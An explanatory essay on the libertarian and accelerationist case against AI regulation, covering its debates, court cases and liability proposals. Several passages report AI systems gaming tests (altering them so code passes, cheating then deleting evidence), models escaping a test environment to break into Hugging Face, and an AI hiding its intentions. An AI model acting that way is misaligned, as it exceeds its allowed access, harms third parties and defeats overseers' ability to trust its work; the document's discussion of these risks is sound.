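# The libertarian and accelerationist case against AI regulation, and the argument for leaving Earth with a superintelligence

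## Who wants advanced AI lightly governed, and what do they oppose?

Opponents of regulating advanced artificial intelligence (AI) want governments to leave its developers largely alone. This view is strongest in the United States. Some who hold it are libertarians, who put individual liberty and property first and think state coercion needs special justification. Others are accelerationists, who want technological progress, in this case AI, to go faster. The two groups overlap. Many in both expect AI to become very powerful, and so they think no government or single company should control it. A few go further and say that whoever owned a powerful enough AI could leave Earth and live beyond anyone's reach. George Hotz, an American programmer, stated this idea plainly in a 2023 debate with the AI researcher Connor Leahy.

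The quarrel became widely public in 2023. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-4 model in March. A week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of new technology, published a letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training more powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Later that year the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who distrusted regulation now had specific proposals to oppose, which called for slowing or stopping the technology itself.

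### The terms of the argument

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, pointed out to Hotz in a second debate that no group of people could beat the chess program Stockfish 15, however long they practised together. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead beyond chess, in fields such as engineering, commerce and military strategy. Hotz had suggested that corporations and governments already count as superintelligences. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that an ordinary person can often point out their mistakes.

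Leahy's definition also includes autonomy. In August 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, he described superintelligences as systems that act in the world fully autonomously and outcompete both individuals and groups at every task. Hotz usually talks about a superintelligence as something a person has, like a computer in the closet. This difference explains much of their disagreement, because under Leahy's definition it is unclear whether such a machine would have an owner in any useful sense.

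Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Suppose a company rewards a programming assistant whenever its code passes a set of tests. The assistant may learn to write good code, as the company intended, or it may learn to alter the tests so that any code passes. Both earn the reward, and engineers cannot simply inspect the system to see which it learned. As Leahy explained to Democracy Now!, they do not write a modern AI system line by line; training on large amounts of data produces billions of numbers, and nobody yet understands what most of them do.

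The word "alignment" causes confusion in the debates, partly because Hotz used it in more than one way. Early in his exchange with Leahy, he said alignment was not a hard problem because an AI that you develop and run on your own computer is on your side. (He treated resistance to manipulation as a separate matter, and thought no one could build a system that a more powerful intelligence could not exploit.) Later he said he did not believe in alignment at all, because nobody can say which values the machine should have. Leahy offered a definition he credited to Yudkowsky, that alignment is whatever, once solved, makes it a good idea to switch on a superintelligence. Hotz complained that this was like defining democracy as the good thing. His complaint is fair, because the definition names the goal without saying what would count as reaching it. But the definition does separate the question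 of who owns the machine from the question of what the machine will do, which Hotz's first usage treats as one.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama models. ChatGPT users, by contrast, send their questions to OpenAI's computers and never have a copy of the model. Hotz calls open-weight models "open source", though that term strictly also requires publishing the program code and, on some definitions, information about the training data. A government can order a company to switch off a service, but it has no practical way to recall a file from thousands of private hard drives. Hotz considers this the main attraction of open models, while Leahy sees it as the main danger.

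Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI, most of which comes from specialised chips. Training one leading model can occupy tens of thousands of them for months. Compute appeals to regulators because they can find a warehouse full of expensive chips much more easily than they can trace the spread of an idea.

An externality is a harm that falls on people who did not agree to the activity causing it. Leahy told Democracy Now! about a recent case in which AI systems at OpenAI broke out of a secure environment and attacked another company. The damage was very small, he said, but the other company had no part in the decision to run those systems. Most libertarians accept that the law may step in when one person's activity harms another who never consented. They can therefore agree with Leahy's principle and still reject the laws he proposes, if they think the harm is unlikely or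 the laws would be worse than the harm.

### What they argue against

Four kinds of rule come up again and again, from the mildest to the most drastic.

- Disclosure and audit laws make developers publish safety plans, report accidents or admit outside inspectors, and critics say that the paperwork weighs most on small firms while doing little for safety.
- Licensing requires a developer to get the state's permission before it trains or releases a model, which critics expect to protect the companies that already have permission.
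- Compute limits forbid training runs above a set size, and critics answer that any fixed ceiling is arbitrary and that enforcing it means watching who owns chips.
- An international halt would have governments jointly stop the development of more powerful AI and police one another's data centres, a degree of coordination that Hotz told Leahy he thought possible only under a tyranny he would rather die than accept.

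Someone can accept the first of these and oppose the last. The people below differ in where on the list their objections begin, and even more in what they fear.

### Four camps

The most conventional advocates of light AI regulation are libertarian policy writers. Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, is the best-known advocate of permissionless innovation, the principle that people may try a new technology without asking first and that the law deals with harms as they appear. Neil Chilson, a lawyer and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute. The Cato Institute is an older libertarian think tank, also in Washington. All of them made much the same case about the internet before applying it to AI.

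Marc Andreessen speaks for a group of investors. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture-capital firm that invests in young technology companies, many of them in AI.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that argues for the fastest possible AI progress. The earliest known reference to it is in a newsletter that four writers published under pseudonyms in May 2022. In December 2023, Forbes identified one of them, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name is a play on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about extinction from AI. Verdon wants civilisation to use ever more energy and spread through the universe, and sees AI as the means. Andreessen put "e/acc" in his social media profile, so there is no sharp boundary between his camp and Verdon's.

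Hotz belongs to none of these. His ideal, which he calls individual sovereignty, is a world in which a household could produce its own food, water, electricity and health care, and in which it would take many people acting together to overpower any one person. He told Leahy that he was not e/acc, but he showed sympathy for its position. Earlier in the same debate, he had said that something like effective accelerationism was one of only two defensible positions on AI, the other being to destroy modern technology and live in the woods.

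| Camp | What it fears most | What law it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian policy writers (Thierer, Chilson, Cato) | Officials who must approve new products, and the useful inventions that then never appear | General law on fraud, discrimination and defective products, enforced after harm occurs |
| Investors (Andreessen, a16z) | Rules that entrench the largest firms, and a Chinese lead in AI | Penalties for harmful uses of AI, preferably under one national standard |
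| e/acc (Verdon) | Stagnation, and central control over technology | Almost none aimed at AI; competition among many AIs is meant to keep them in check |
| Individual sovereignty (Hotz) | One person or a small group with a superintelligence when everyone else has none | A ceiling on the share of the world's compute that one organisation may hold |

Surprisingly, Hotz told Leahy that he would support a law to stop any organisation from acquiring 51 percent of the world's compute, and he was willing to consider a ceiling as low as 20 percent. The 51 percent figure comes from cryptocurrency, where anyone who controls most of a network's computing power can cheat the rest. A strict defender of property rights would struggle to accept such a law, since it could stop a company from buying chips from a willing seller. Hotz can accept it because he objects to concentrated power, and he distrusts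 Google and OpenAI about as much as he distrusts federal agents. The libertarian writers mostly tolerate large companies as long as competitors can enter the market.

Several of these people also stand to gain from the policies they recommend. a16z owns shares in AI companies, Verdon founded a company that designs AI chips, and Hotz's current firm makes computers for AI. These interests are a reason to check their factual claims carefully, but have no bearing on whether the arguments are sound. Their opponents in the large laboratories have commercial interests too.

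All four camps differ from people who oppose particular AI laws only because they think superintelligence is far off. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, gave the best-known version of that view in 2015, when he compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If a superintelligence were due next year, people who hold that view would lose their objection and might well support strict controls. Hotz would object more strongly, because whoever ran the controls would have more to gain.

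In practice, people mix the two. Hotz told Yudkowsky in 2023 that he expected no superintelligence within ten years, and he pressed the point because politicians would want a date before they acted. But he does not doubt that machines will overtake people, as he said at the start of his debate with Leahy, and his case against a halt does not depend on the ten-year forecast. It is harder to judge how much the libertarian writers' case depends on timing, since courts and existing law work best when harms happen one at a time and leave someone able to sue.

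### Hotz, Leahy and Yudkowsky

Hotz, born in New Jersey in 1989, first became known as geohot for breaking the restrictions on Apple's iPhone. He later reverse-engineered Sony's PlayStation 3, and Sony sued him. In 2015 he started comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems. Korosec (2016), in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild*, reports that the US road-safety agency sent an inquiry about his first product, a kit that let ordinary cars drive themselves in certain conditions. Hotz replied on Twitter that he would rather be "building amazing tech than dealing with regulators and lawyers", and appeared to drop the product. Five weeks later he released the software to the public.

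Both sides in the current debate could cite that episode. The agency only requested information and didn't ban the kit, but that was enough to stop Hotz from selling it. The software then reached the public anyway, with the agency's questions about its safety unanswered.

Hotz worked at comma.ai until November 2025. From late 2022 he also built tinygrad, simple software for running neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, and founded a company around it called tiny corp. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, from June 2023, the aim was to let anyone run such a network on any device. In the same interview, Fridman asked whether he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would almost surely kill everyone. Hotz said yes, though perhaps for a different reason, but then narrowed his claim to say that AI would destroy present-day society and the human species would survive.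 He saw the danger as other people using AI to manipulate and dominate.

Yudkowsky is a self-taught American researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. He has argued for about two decades that a superintelligence would by default be fatal to humanity, and he wants an international halt to AI development. Hotz says he moved to Berkeley in 2014, went to the institute's office and announced that he was there to join the cult. He came away thinking that its members understood intelligence well but politics badly.

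Leahy, who is German-American, came to a similar fear by a different route. In 2019, as a student, he rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 model in his college room, and the following year he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to make an open version of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. Leahy, who argued against Hotz's plan to publish powerful AI, had thus helped start one of the best-known efforts to do so. He then founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, and is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. He told Democracy Now! that governments should make creating superintelligence a crime, as they would if a private company tried to build a nuclear bomb. In 2023 he asked only for a temporary limit on the compute that goes into AI.

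Hotz and Leahy debated that summer on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. They agreed that humanity was in serious trouble, and Leahy accepted most of Hotz's opening statement. They disagreed about the cause, because Hotz feared that a few people would control a superintelligence, while Leahy doubted that anyone would be in control of it.

The debate with Yudkowsky was streamed live on Twitter and YouTube. Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023) dates it to 15 August 2023. Dwarkesh Patel, a science and technology podcaster, moderated but rarely intervened, and Hotz chose most of the questions. Hotz granted at the start that an AI might improve its own design and that a very intelligent machine need not have good aims. He spent much of the first half on how fast this could happen. Both debates were improvised, and Hotz sometimes changed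 his position within a few minutes, as he did on the meaning of alignment. Readers therefore have to piece together his views from spoken remarks, some of them jokes, whereas Thierer set out his in a book.

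## Why do libertarians expect regulation to do more harm than good?

Most libertarians who oppose AI regulation think that the people who write and enforce the rules will do worse than the people they regulate, though they seldom claim that AI is harmless. They give five main reasons for expecting this. Economists and lawyers worked out most of these reasons long before modern AI, in disputes about planned economies, airlines and the internet.

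### Regulators lack the knowledge they would need

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, published "The Use of Knowledge in Society" in 1945, when economists were debating whether a government could plan an economy. He argued that the knowledge a planner needs exists only in scattered pieces, held by people who know a particular factory, customer or shipping route, and that much of it never reaches a report. Prices let these people coordinate anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without having to know why.

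Libertarians argue that a regulator can write a good AI rule only if it knows what people will use the technology for and what they will lose under each restriction. But nobody knows this in advance, because hospitals, schools and programmers find the uses by trying things. Rules written early will therefore block some useful products that no official had imagined. The officials will probably never find out, because those products will have no customers to complain about losing them.

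The best reply is that prices reflect what buyers want and what chips cost, but not harm to outsiders. A company that trains a dangerous model pays for the electricity but not for the risk it puts on everyone else. Developers also lack the missing knowledge, since they cannot inspect a trained model to see what it will do. Hayek accepted this kind of exception, writing in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that banning certain poisons, or requiring precautions in their use, was compatible with a competitive market. His argument is therefore strong against detailed rules on how hospitals may use AI, but much weaker against a simple limit on something known to be dangerous.

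### Incumbents capture the rules

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. An established company may gain millions from a rule that keeps out competitors, so it pays for lobbyists and experts, while each consumer loses only a few dollars and has little reason to fight the rule. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new major carrier into the market since it began regulating American airlines in 1938.

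Critics of AI regulation saw the same thing happening in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. Andreessen replied the next month with the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans removed their legal competition. In Andreessen's version, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies are the bootleggers. He and his partner Ben Horowitz developed the point in "The Little Tech Agenda" (2024), arguing that start-ups cannot afford legal costs that are minor for a large company.

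A more recent proposal, Google's plan for a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, gives them further grounds for suspicion. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, discussed it on the Lawfare podcast in July 2026 (Frazier and Walker, 2026). An industry-based body would govern the most advanced systems under a federal agency's supervision, much as FINRA, a private organisation, regulates American stockbrokers. Existing law would cover weaker systems. The plan may be sensible, since the industry has most of the expertise, but it also puts the regulated companies very close to the regulator.

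Legislators can partly address this concern by exempting small firms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, puts its heaviest duties on developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. A commentary in Fortune (2026) accepts the worry about incumbents but still recommends continuous independent assessment of how AI systems behave, provided the burden does not favour entrenched companies over start-ups and open-source developers. Stigler's theory also fits the AI industry only partly, because several of the largest companies lobbied against an earlier Californian bill aimed mainly at them.

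### New technology should not need permission

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Thierer argues against the precautionary principle, which in its strict form requires a developer to show that a product is safe before selling it. Thierer would instead require anyone who wants to stop the product to show that it does serious harm.

He gives two reasons. People usually adapt to new technology and correct its faults as they appear, and nobody can list the benefits of an invention before people have used it. A rule built around the worst case would therefore prevent many good outcomes in order to avoid a few bad ones that society could have repaired. His main evidence is the commercial internet. In the 1990s American companies could put a service online without a licence, and a 1996 law protected them from most lawsuits over what their users posted. Thierer credits those decisions with much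 of the American lead over Europe in internet business. (Accelerationists add that delay has victims of its own, such as patients who die waiting for a cure.)

The argument's obvious weakness is its assumption that mistakes can be repaired. People could take down a bad website and build a better one. Thierer accepts precaution where a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. An uncontrolled superintelligence would meet the last two conditions, so he and his critics disagree less about the principle than about how probable and how near the disaster is.

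### Existing law already covers the harms

Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, argued on a16z's podcast in July 2026 that governments are rushing to regulate a technology they do not yet understand. He also argued that existing laws may already deal with many of the risks (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Steven Sinofsky*).

Libertarians argue that where existing law already covers the conduct, a new AI statute adds only cost and confusion. The idea goes back at least to 1996, when Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge, told a conference on internet law that there was no more need for a law of cyberspace than for a "law of the horse". Courts settled disputes about horses under the general rules of property, contract and injury. Similarly, a company that uses a chatbot to deceive customers commits fraud, and an employer whose software rejects applicants because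 they are women breaks discrimination law. Four US agencies said jointly in 2023 that they would enforce their existing laws against companies that used AI.

An incident the same month as Sinofsky's interview was harder to fit into existing law. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leahy mentioned this attack to Democracy Now!. The main US computer-crime statute punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended this. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but a court would have to decide what reasonable care means in a kind of test that hardly anyone had run before. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the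 public and the European Union's AI regulators. The institute contrasts this with recent assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events.

Sinofsky claimed that existing laws cover *many* of the risks. This is probably true, since most AI harms so far involve a person or company doing something already illegal. The claim is weakest for harms that nobody intended and only the developer knows about.

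### The state is the most dangerous user

Libertarians also worry about what officials will do with power over AI. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American governments gained new powers in each war or depression and never gave all of them back. Governments have armies, police and prisons, and AI would let them watch and coerce more people with fewer staff. If both points are right, a safety law that gives officials control of AI may put the technology in the hands of those best placed to abuse it.

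Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, applied this reasoning to alignment in his 2026 essay *2023*. He divides alignment into the technical problem of making a system hold to any set of values, the philosophical problem of which values to choose, and the political problem of who chooses. He thinks a government must never settle the last two, because people will soon use AI systems to work, argue and express themselves, and an official definition of "aligned" would affect how they do all three.

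The American government's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good test of the argument. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon insisted on the right to "all lawful uses".

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency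 to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and had not given it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. The Cato Institute and several civil-liberties groups had filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic, in which they argued that a developer's choices about how its model responds are a form of speech, like an editor's choices about what to print.

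A second court, however, upheld a separate designation that the Pentagon had made under a different statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeal judges in Washington ruled two to one on 25 September. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks, and that the company's good intentions made no difference. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate Claude once the military had installed it, but the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. The Pentagon can therefore bar contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, but the rest of the government can still buy Claude.

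Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, it argued that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreigners to every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a think tank close to Trump had sided with the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own warnings about advanced AI. A company that warns the public about AI may thus be giving officials reasons to act against it.

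Libertarians can fairly claim this episode as support. The Pentagon was entitled to choose another supplier, as Judge Lin said, but Hegseth went much further to punish a developer that would not help with surveillance. Yet he did this with procurement law, after threatening to use a statute from the Korean War, so the absence of an AI safety law did not protect Anthropic. *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Microsoft's president, who described the administration's approach as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". A licensing agency with wide discretion would have given Hegseth another threat to use, but a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal might have left officials less room for threats. On balance, the dispute supports having narrow and predictable rules rather than none.

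The free-speech argument has limits too. Ball treats alignment as speech, so on his view the US Constitution would protect a developer's choice of values for its model. He does not treat building data centres or installing chips as speech, and says he would need other grounds to object to rules on those. A limit on compute would therefore have to be judged on its merits.

### Is the catastrophic risk unproven?

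Many libertarians would add that the case for drastic regulation fails even without these five arguments, because nobody has shown that the catastrophe is likely. Chilson (2026) argued this in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in the libertarian magazine Reason. He wrote that their claim that superintelligence would kill everyone is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, but they support it with thought experiments. He also objected to their definition of intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. If intelligence includes steering the world, a more intelligent machine has more control by definition, and Yudkowsky and Soares no longer have to show how it would get that control.

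Ball gives a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could take over the world. He imagines asking one to predict exactly where every river will run in fifty years on a dry planet that is about to get rain. He thinks that no amount of intelligence would give the answer sooner than waiting, because some processes have no shortcut. He adds Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered among many people. No single employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, has all the knowledge the company uses, and a machine could not deduce it from first principles. Taking over the world would require a great deal of such knowledge, along with capital and many experiments, so Ball concludes that even a hostile superintelligence would fail. But he says he would support a ban on AI development if he thought a machine could go almost overnight from today's science to full molecular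 engineering.

In *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, the philosopher Michael Huemer starts with AI researchers' record of bad forecasts. In 1958 two leading researchers predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty years for a computer to beat the champion. This is a good reason to distrust predicted dates, though not to expect that the predicted events will never happen, since a computer did eventually win.

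A reader replied beneath Ball's essay that an AI would only have to do the work people already do, such as building chip factories and running economies with ordinary foresight, and would not have to predict rivers. If machines could do all of that faster and in enormous numbers, the reader argued, they could get by without us, and a takeover would require only politics, industry and biological weapons. The reader's argument seems stronger. Ball's examples show that a superintelligence would not know everything, but that doesn't rule out a takeover, since people have taken over countries while knowing very little.

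In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) objects to the standard of proof. He argues that engineers normally learn from failures, but here the first serious failure might kill the people who would have learned from it. He also cites developers' observations that recent models often recognise when they are being tested, and that some have cheated on programming tests and then removed the evidence. Anthropic's Mythos model found serious security flaws in every major operating system and browser, which he says people would have dismissed as fantasy in 2024. These observations make parts of his story more credible, but none of them shows that a superintelligence would want to kill everyone or could do it, so Chilson is right that the central claim remains unproven. Chilson would still need to say what evidence short of the disaster would change his mind.

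### Customers, neighbours and the rest of the planet

Libertarians judge whether force is justified by John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), which allows society to restrain a person against their will only to prevent harm to others. Mill would leave alone someone who takes a dangerous drug, since they harm mainly themselves, but his principle allows society to restrain someone who fires a gun into a crowd, even if the bullet misses, because the shot endangers others.

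Risk makes the principle harder to apply, because almost everything people do puts someone else in a little danger. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick struggled with this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought a community could forbid a very risky activity before anyone was hurt, but should compensate people whom the ban put at a real disadvantage, such as a person with epilepsy who is not allowed to drive. His view would permit a ban on some AI work if the risk were high enough, perhaps with compensation for those who lost out.

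Yudkowsky, who grew up on libertarian writing, sorts dangerous products by who they could harm. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, his strong default is to leave the decision to them and the company. If it may kill bystanders, as cigarette smoke can, he thinks cities and countries should try different laws and let people choose where to live. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, he thinks governments must handle it by treaty. He puts superintelligence in this last group because moving to another city or country would protect nobody.

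A libertarian can accept all of this and still oppose most AI laws. Bad advice from a chatbot mostly harms the person who asked for it. AI used for fraud harms other people, but national courts can usually deal with that. Only someone who believes a superintelligence could get out of control has to treat its development as a danger to the whole planet. If we assume that it could, and that the harm would be permanent, the five arguments apply very differently.

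Permissionless innovation fails, by Thierer's own exception for irreversible catastrophes, unless he can show that this one is improbable or distant. The argument from existing law fails as well, since courts mostly act after an injury. (A judge can order someone to stop a dangerous activity beforehand, but normally wants proof that the harm is close, and the order has little force in another country.)

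Hayek's argument is still partly right. Officials would be bad at deciding which AI products are worth having, and any ceiling on compute would be partly a guess. But markets improve through trial and error, which doesn't work if an error kills everyone. Stigler's argument is also partly right, but a rule that prevented extinction would be worth having even if it enriched Google. The greater danger is that the companies would persuade the regulator to leave their riskiest work alone.

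Libertarian fear of the state is no weaker when the danger from AI is worldwide, and it may be stronger. A worldwide danger seems to call for worldwide government powers, and a worldwide tyranny could be very hard to reverse. People disagree about whether an international limit on AI would need such powers.

### Liability as the libertarian alternative

Some libertarians and economists think courts could control even very large risks if legislators changed the law of damages. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have a strong reason to be careful. It could use its own knowledge of its systems to decide how, without instructions from officials, which answers Hayek's objection.

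To win damages under ordinary negligence law, an injured person must prove that the developer was careless. In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, proposed strict liability, which makes the developer pay for the harm however careful it was. Courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, and Weil would have them apply it to training and releasing advanced AI.

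But no company can pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant that can't cover the damages it owes "judgment-proof". Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one percent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners can lose only the company. Their own expected loss is one percent of its value, or $1 billion, so they will take far too little care.

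Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. An insurer would inspect the developer's work and charge more for dangerous practices, and a developer that no insurer would cover could not go ahead. This is in effect a licence issued by a private company instead of an official. One precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which has required American nuclear operators to carry insurance since 1957. Congress also capped the industry's total liability, because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Insurers also have no reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

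Weil therefore wants courts to punish near misses. If an accident did limited damage but could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for that risk as well as for the damage. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people would cause 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion in expected harm if each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use. If the same project has a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident that reaches court, the court would have to charge the developer $800 billion for that accident for the expected charge to equal $80 billion.

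Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who thinks a sudden AI takeover unlikely, suggested a formula in a 2023 blog post, "Foom Liability". ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively.) The damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount, F is a number above one, and N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include deception, self-improvement, theft and an AI fighting its owners for control. With M at $1 million, H at $4 million and F at 3, an accident with no warning signs would cost the developer $5 million. The same accident with five of them would cost about $1.2 billion. Hanson's scheme has a real attraction for both sides, because someone who thinks a takeover impossible should expect the largest penalties never to fall due.

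Both proposals face legal and practical problems. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for harm, and Hanson's example far exceeds that ratio. Victims would also struggle to collect from a developer abroad. Companies would have a strong reason to hide near misses that carried very large penalties, so the scheme would probably need a law requiring companies to report accidents, which is one of the milder forms of regulation that libertarians hoped to avoid.

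Relying on courts to punish accidents would also work only if smaller accidents came first. Yudkowsky expects that a superhuman AI might hide its intentions until it was ready to act, in which case there would be no earlier accident to punish.

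## Why do accelerationists want AI to advance faster?

Accelerationists want AI to advance quickly, whereas libertarians would let developers and their customers set the pace, fast or slow. Some accelerationists appeal to physics, and others to the people who will die while waiting for a cure. A few would be content for machines to take over from humans altogether. People who accept one of these arguments often reject the others.

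### Siding with the universe

In a Twitter conversation in March 2023, Verdon, the physicist behind the name Beff Jezos, described how e/acc began. According to diyhpl.us' transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he met the other founders in online discussions about the meaning of life. They bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety researchers, whom they saw as hall monitors trying to control everyone else.

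Some accelerationists base their case on physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture energy from its surroundings and release it as heat. On their account, living things replicate because more copies use more energy, and intelligence helps them find it. They consider capitalism a form of intelligence too, because it moves resources to the companies and states that use them best. They want people to help this process along, which they call following the "will of the universe".

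They credit the starting point to Jeremy England, an American physicist. In "Statistical Physics of Self-Replication" (2013), England asked how much entropy something must produce in order to copy itself. (Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and it rises when concentrated energy spreads out as heat.) He used a result by the chemist Gavin Crooks, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards. The more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to reverse. For something that copies itself at a rate g and whose copies fall apart at a rate δ, England found that

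ΔS ≥ k ln(g/δ)

where ΔS is the total entropy that each copying produces and k is a constant of nature. A replicator that multiplies quickly and rarely falls apart must therefore produce more entropy. England tried this on an RNA molecule that doubles in about an hour and whose key chemical bond would last about four years. The minimum heat came to about 7 kilocalories per mole, and the real reaction gives off about 10, so the molecule works close to the limit.

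In later work he proposed "dissipative adaptation", the idea that matter continually driven by light or another outside force may settle into arrangements that absorb energy from that force unusually well, because changes that release a lot of heat are hard to reverse.

England's work does not establish the conclusion Jezos and bayeslord draw from it, that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more energy. His inequality sets a minimum for the energy a replicator wastes, and a replicator gains nothing by wasting ten times that amount. Crooks's result compares a process with its own reverse, not two possible futures. When England compared different outcomes, the energy absorbed was only one factor, alongside how easily the matter could reach each arrangement. He also did not derive anything about markets or nations.

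Even if the accelerationists' physics were right, it would not be enough to show what people should do, because, as David Hume argued in 1739, facts about what happens cannot by themselves establish what ought to happen. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gave the example of a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the ecology, but that would not justify leaving the cancer untreated.

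Producing entropy would also be a strange goal. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and turns nearly all of it into low-grade heat, while human civilisation uses about 20 terawatts. By a rough calculation, painting the Sahara black would add several hundred terawatts to that heat, far more than civilisation uses. Verdon obviously wants a larger and cleverer civilisation, not more entropy. That may be a good goal, but he needs a reason for it from outside physics.

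In the forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, one critic complains that supporters answer this objection by changing the subject and saying that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. If that were true, the movement would be unnecessary.

The most persuasive argument in the founders' post is that central control relies on simple models of a complicated world, and that a society adapts better when people are free to try many different things. This argument hardly depends on thermodynamics and is close to Hayek's. The founders also cite Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection improves a population faster when its members differ more in fitness. But the theorem has the same limit as trial and error in markets, because it describes populations in which the failures die and the rest carry on.

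### What a year's delay costs

Andreessen argues from AI's expected benefits rather than from physics. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), he predicted that every child would have an endlessly patient AI tutor, every scientist would have an AI collaborator, and economic growth would speed up. He dismissed the usual fears, including extinction, unemployment and criminal misuse, as either mistaken or manageable under existing law. He was most concerned that China would get ahead.

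On extinction, he argued that an AI cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive and evolution has given it no drives. This is a weak reply, since a system does not need to be alive to pursue a goal it acquired in training, or to break into Hugging Face, as OpenAI models did.

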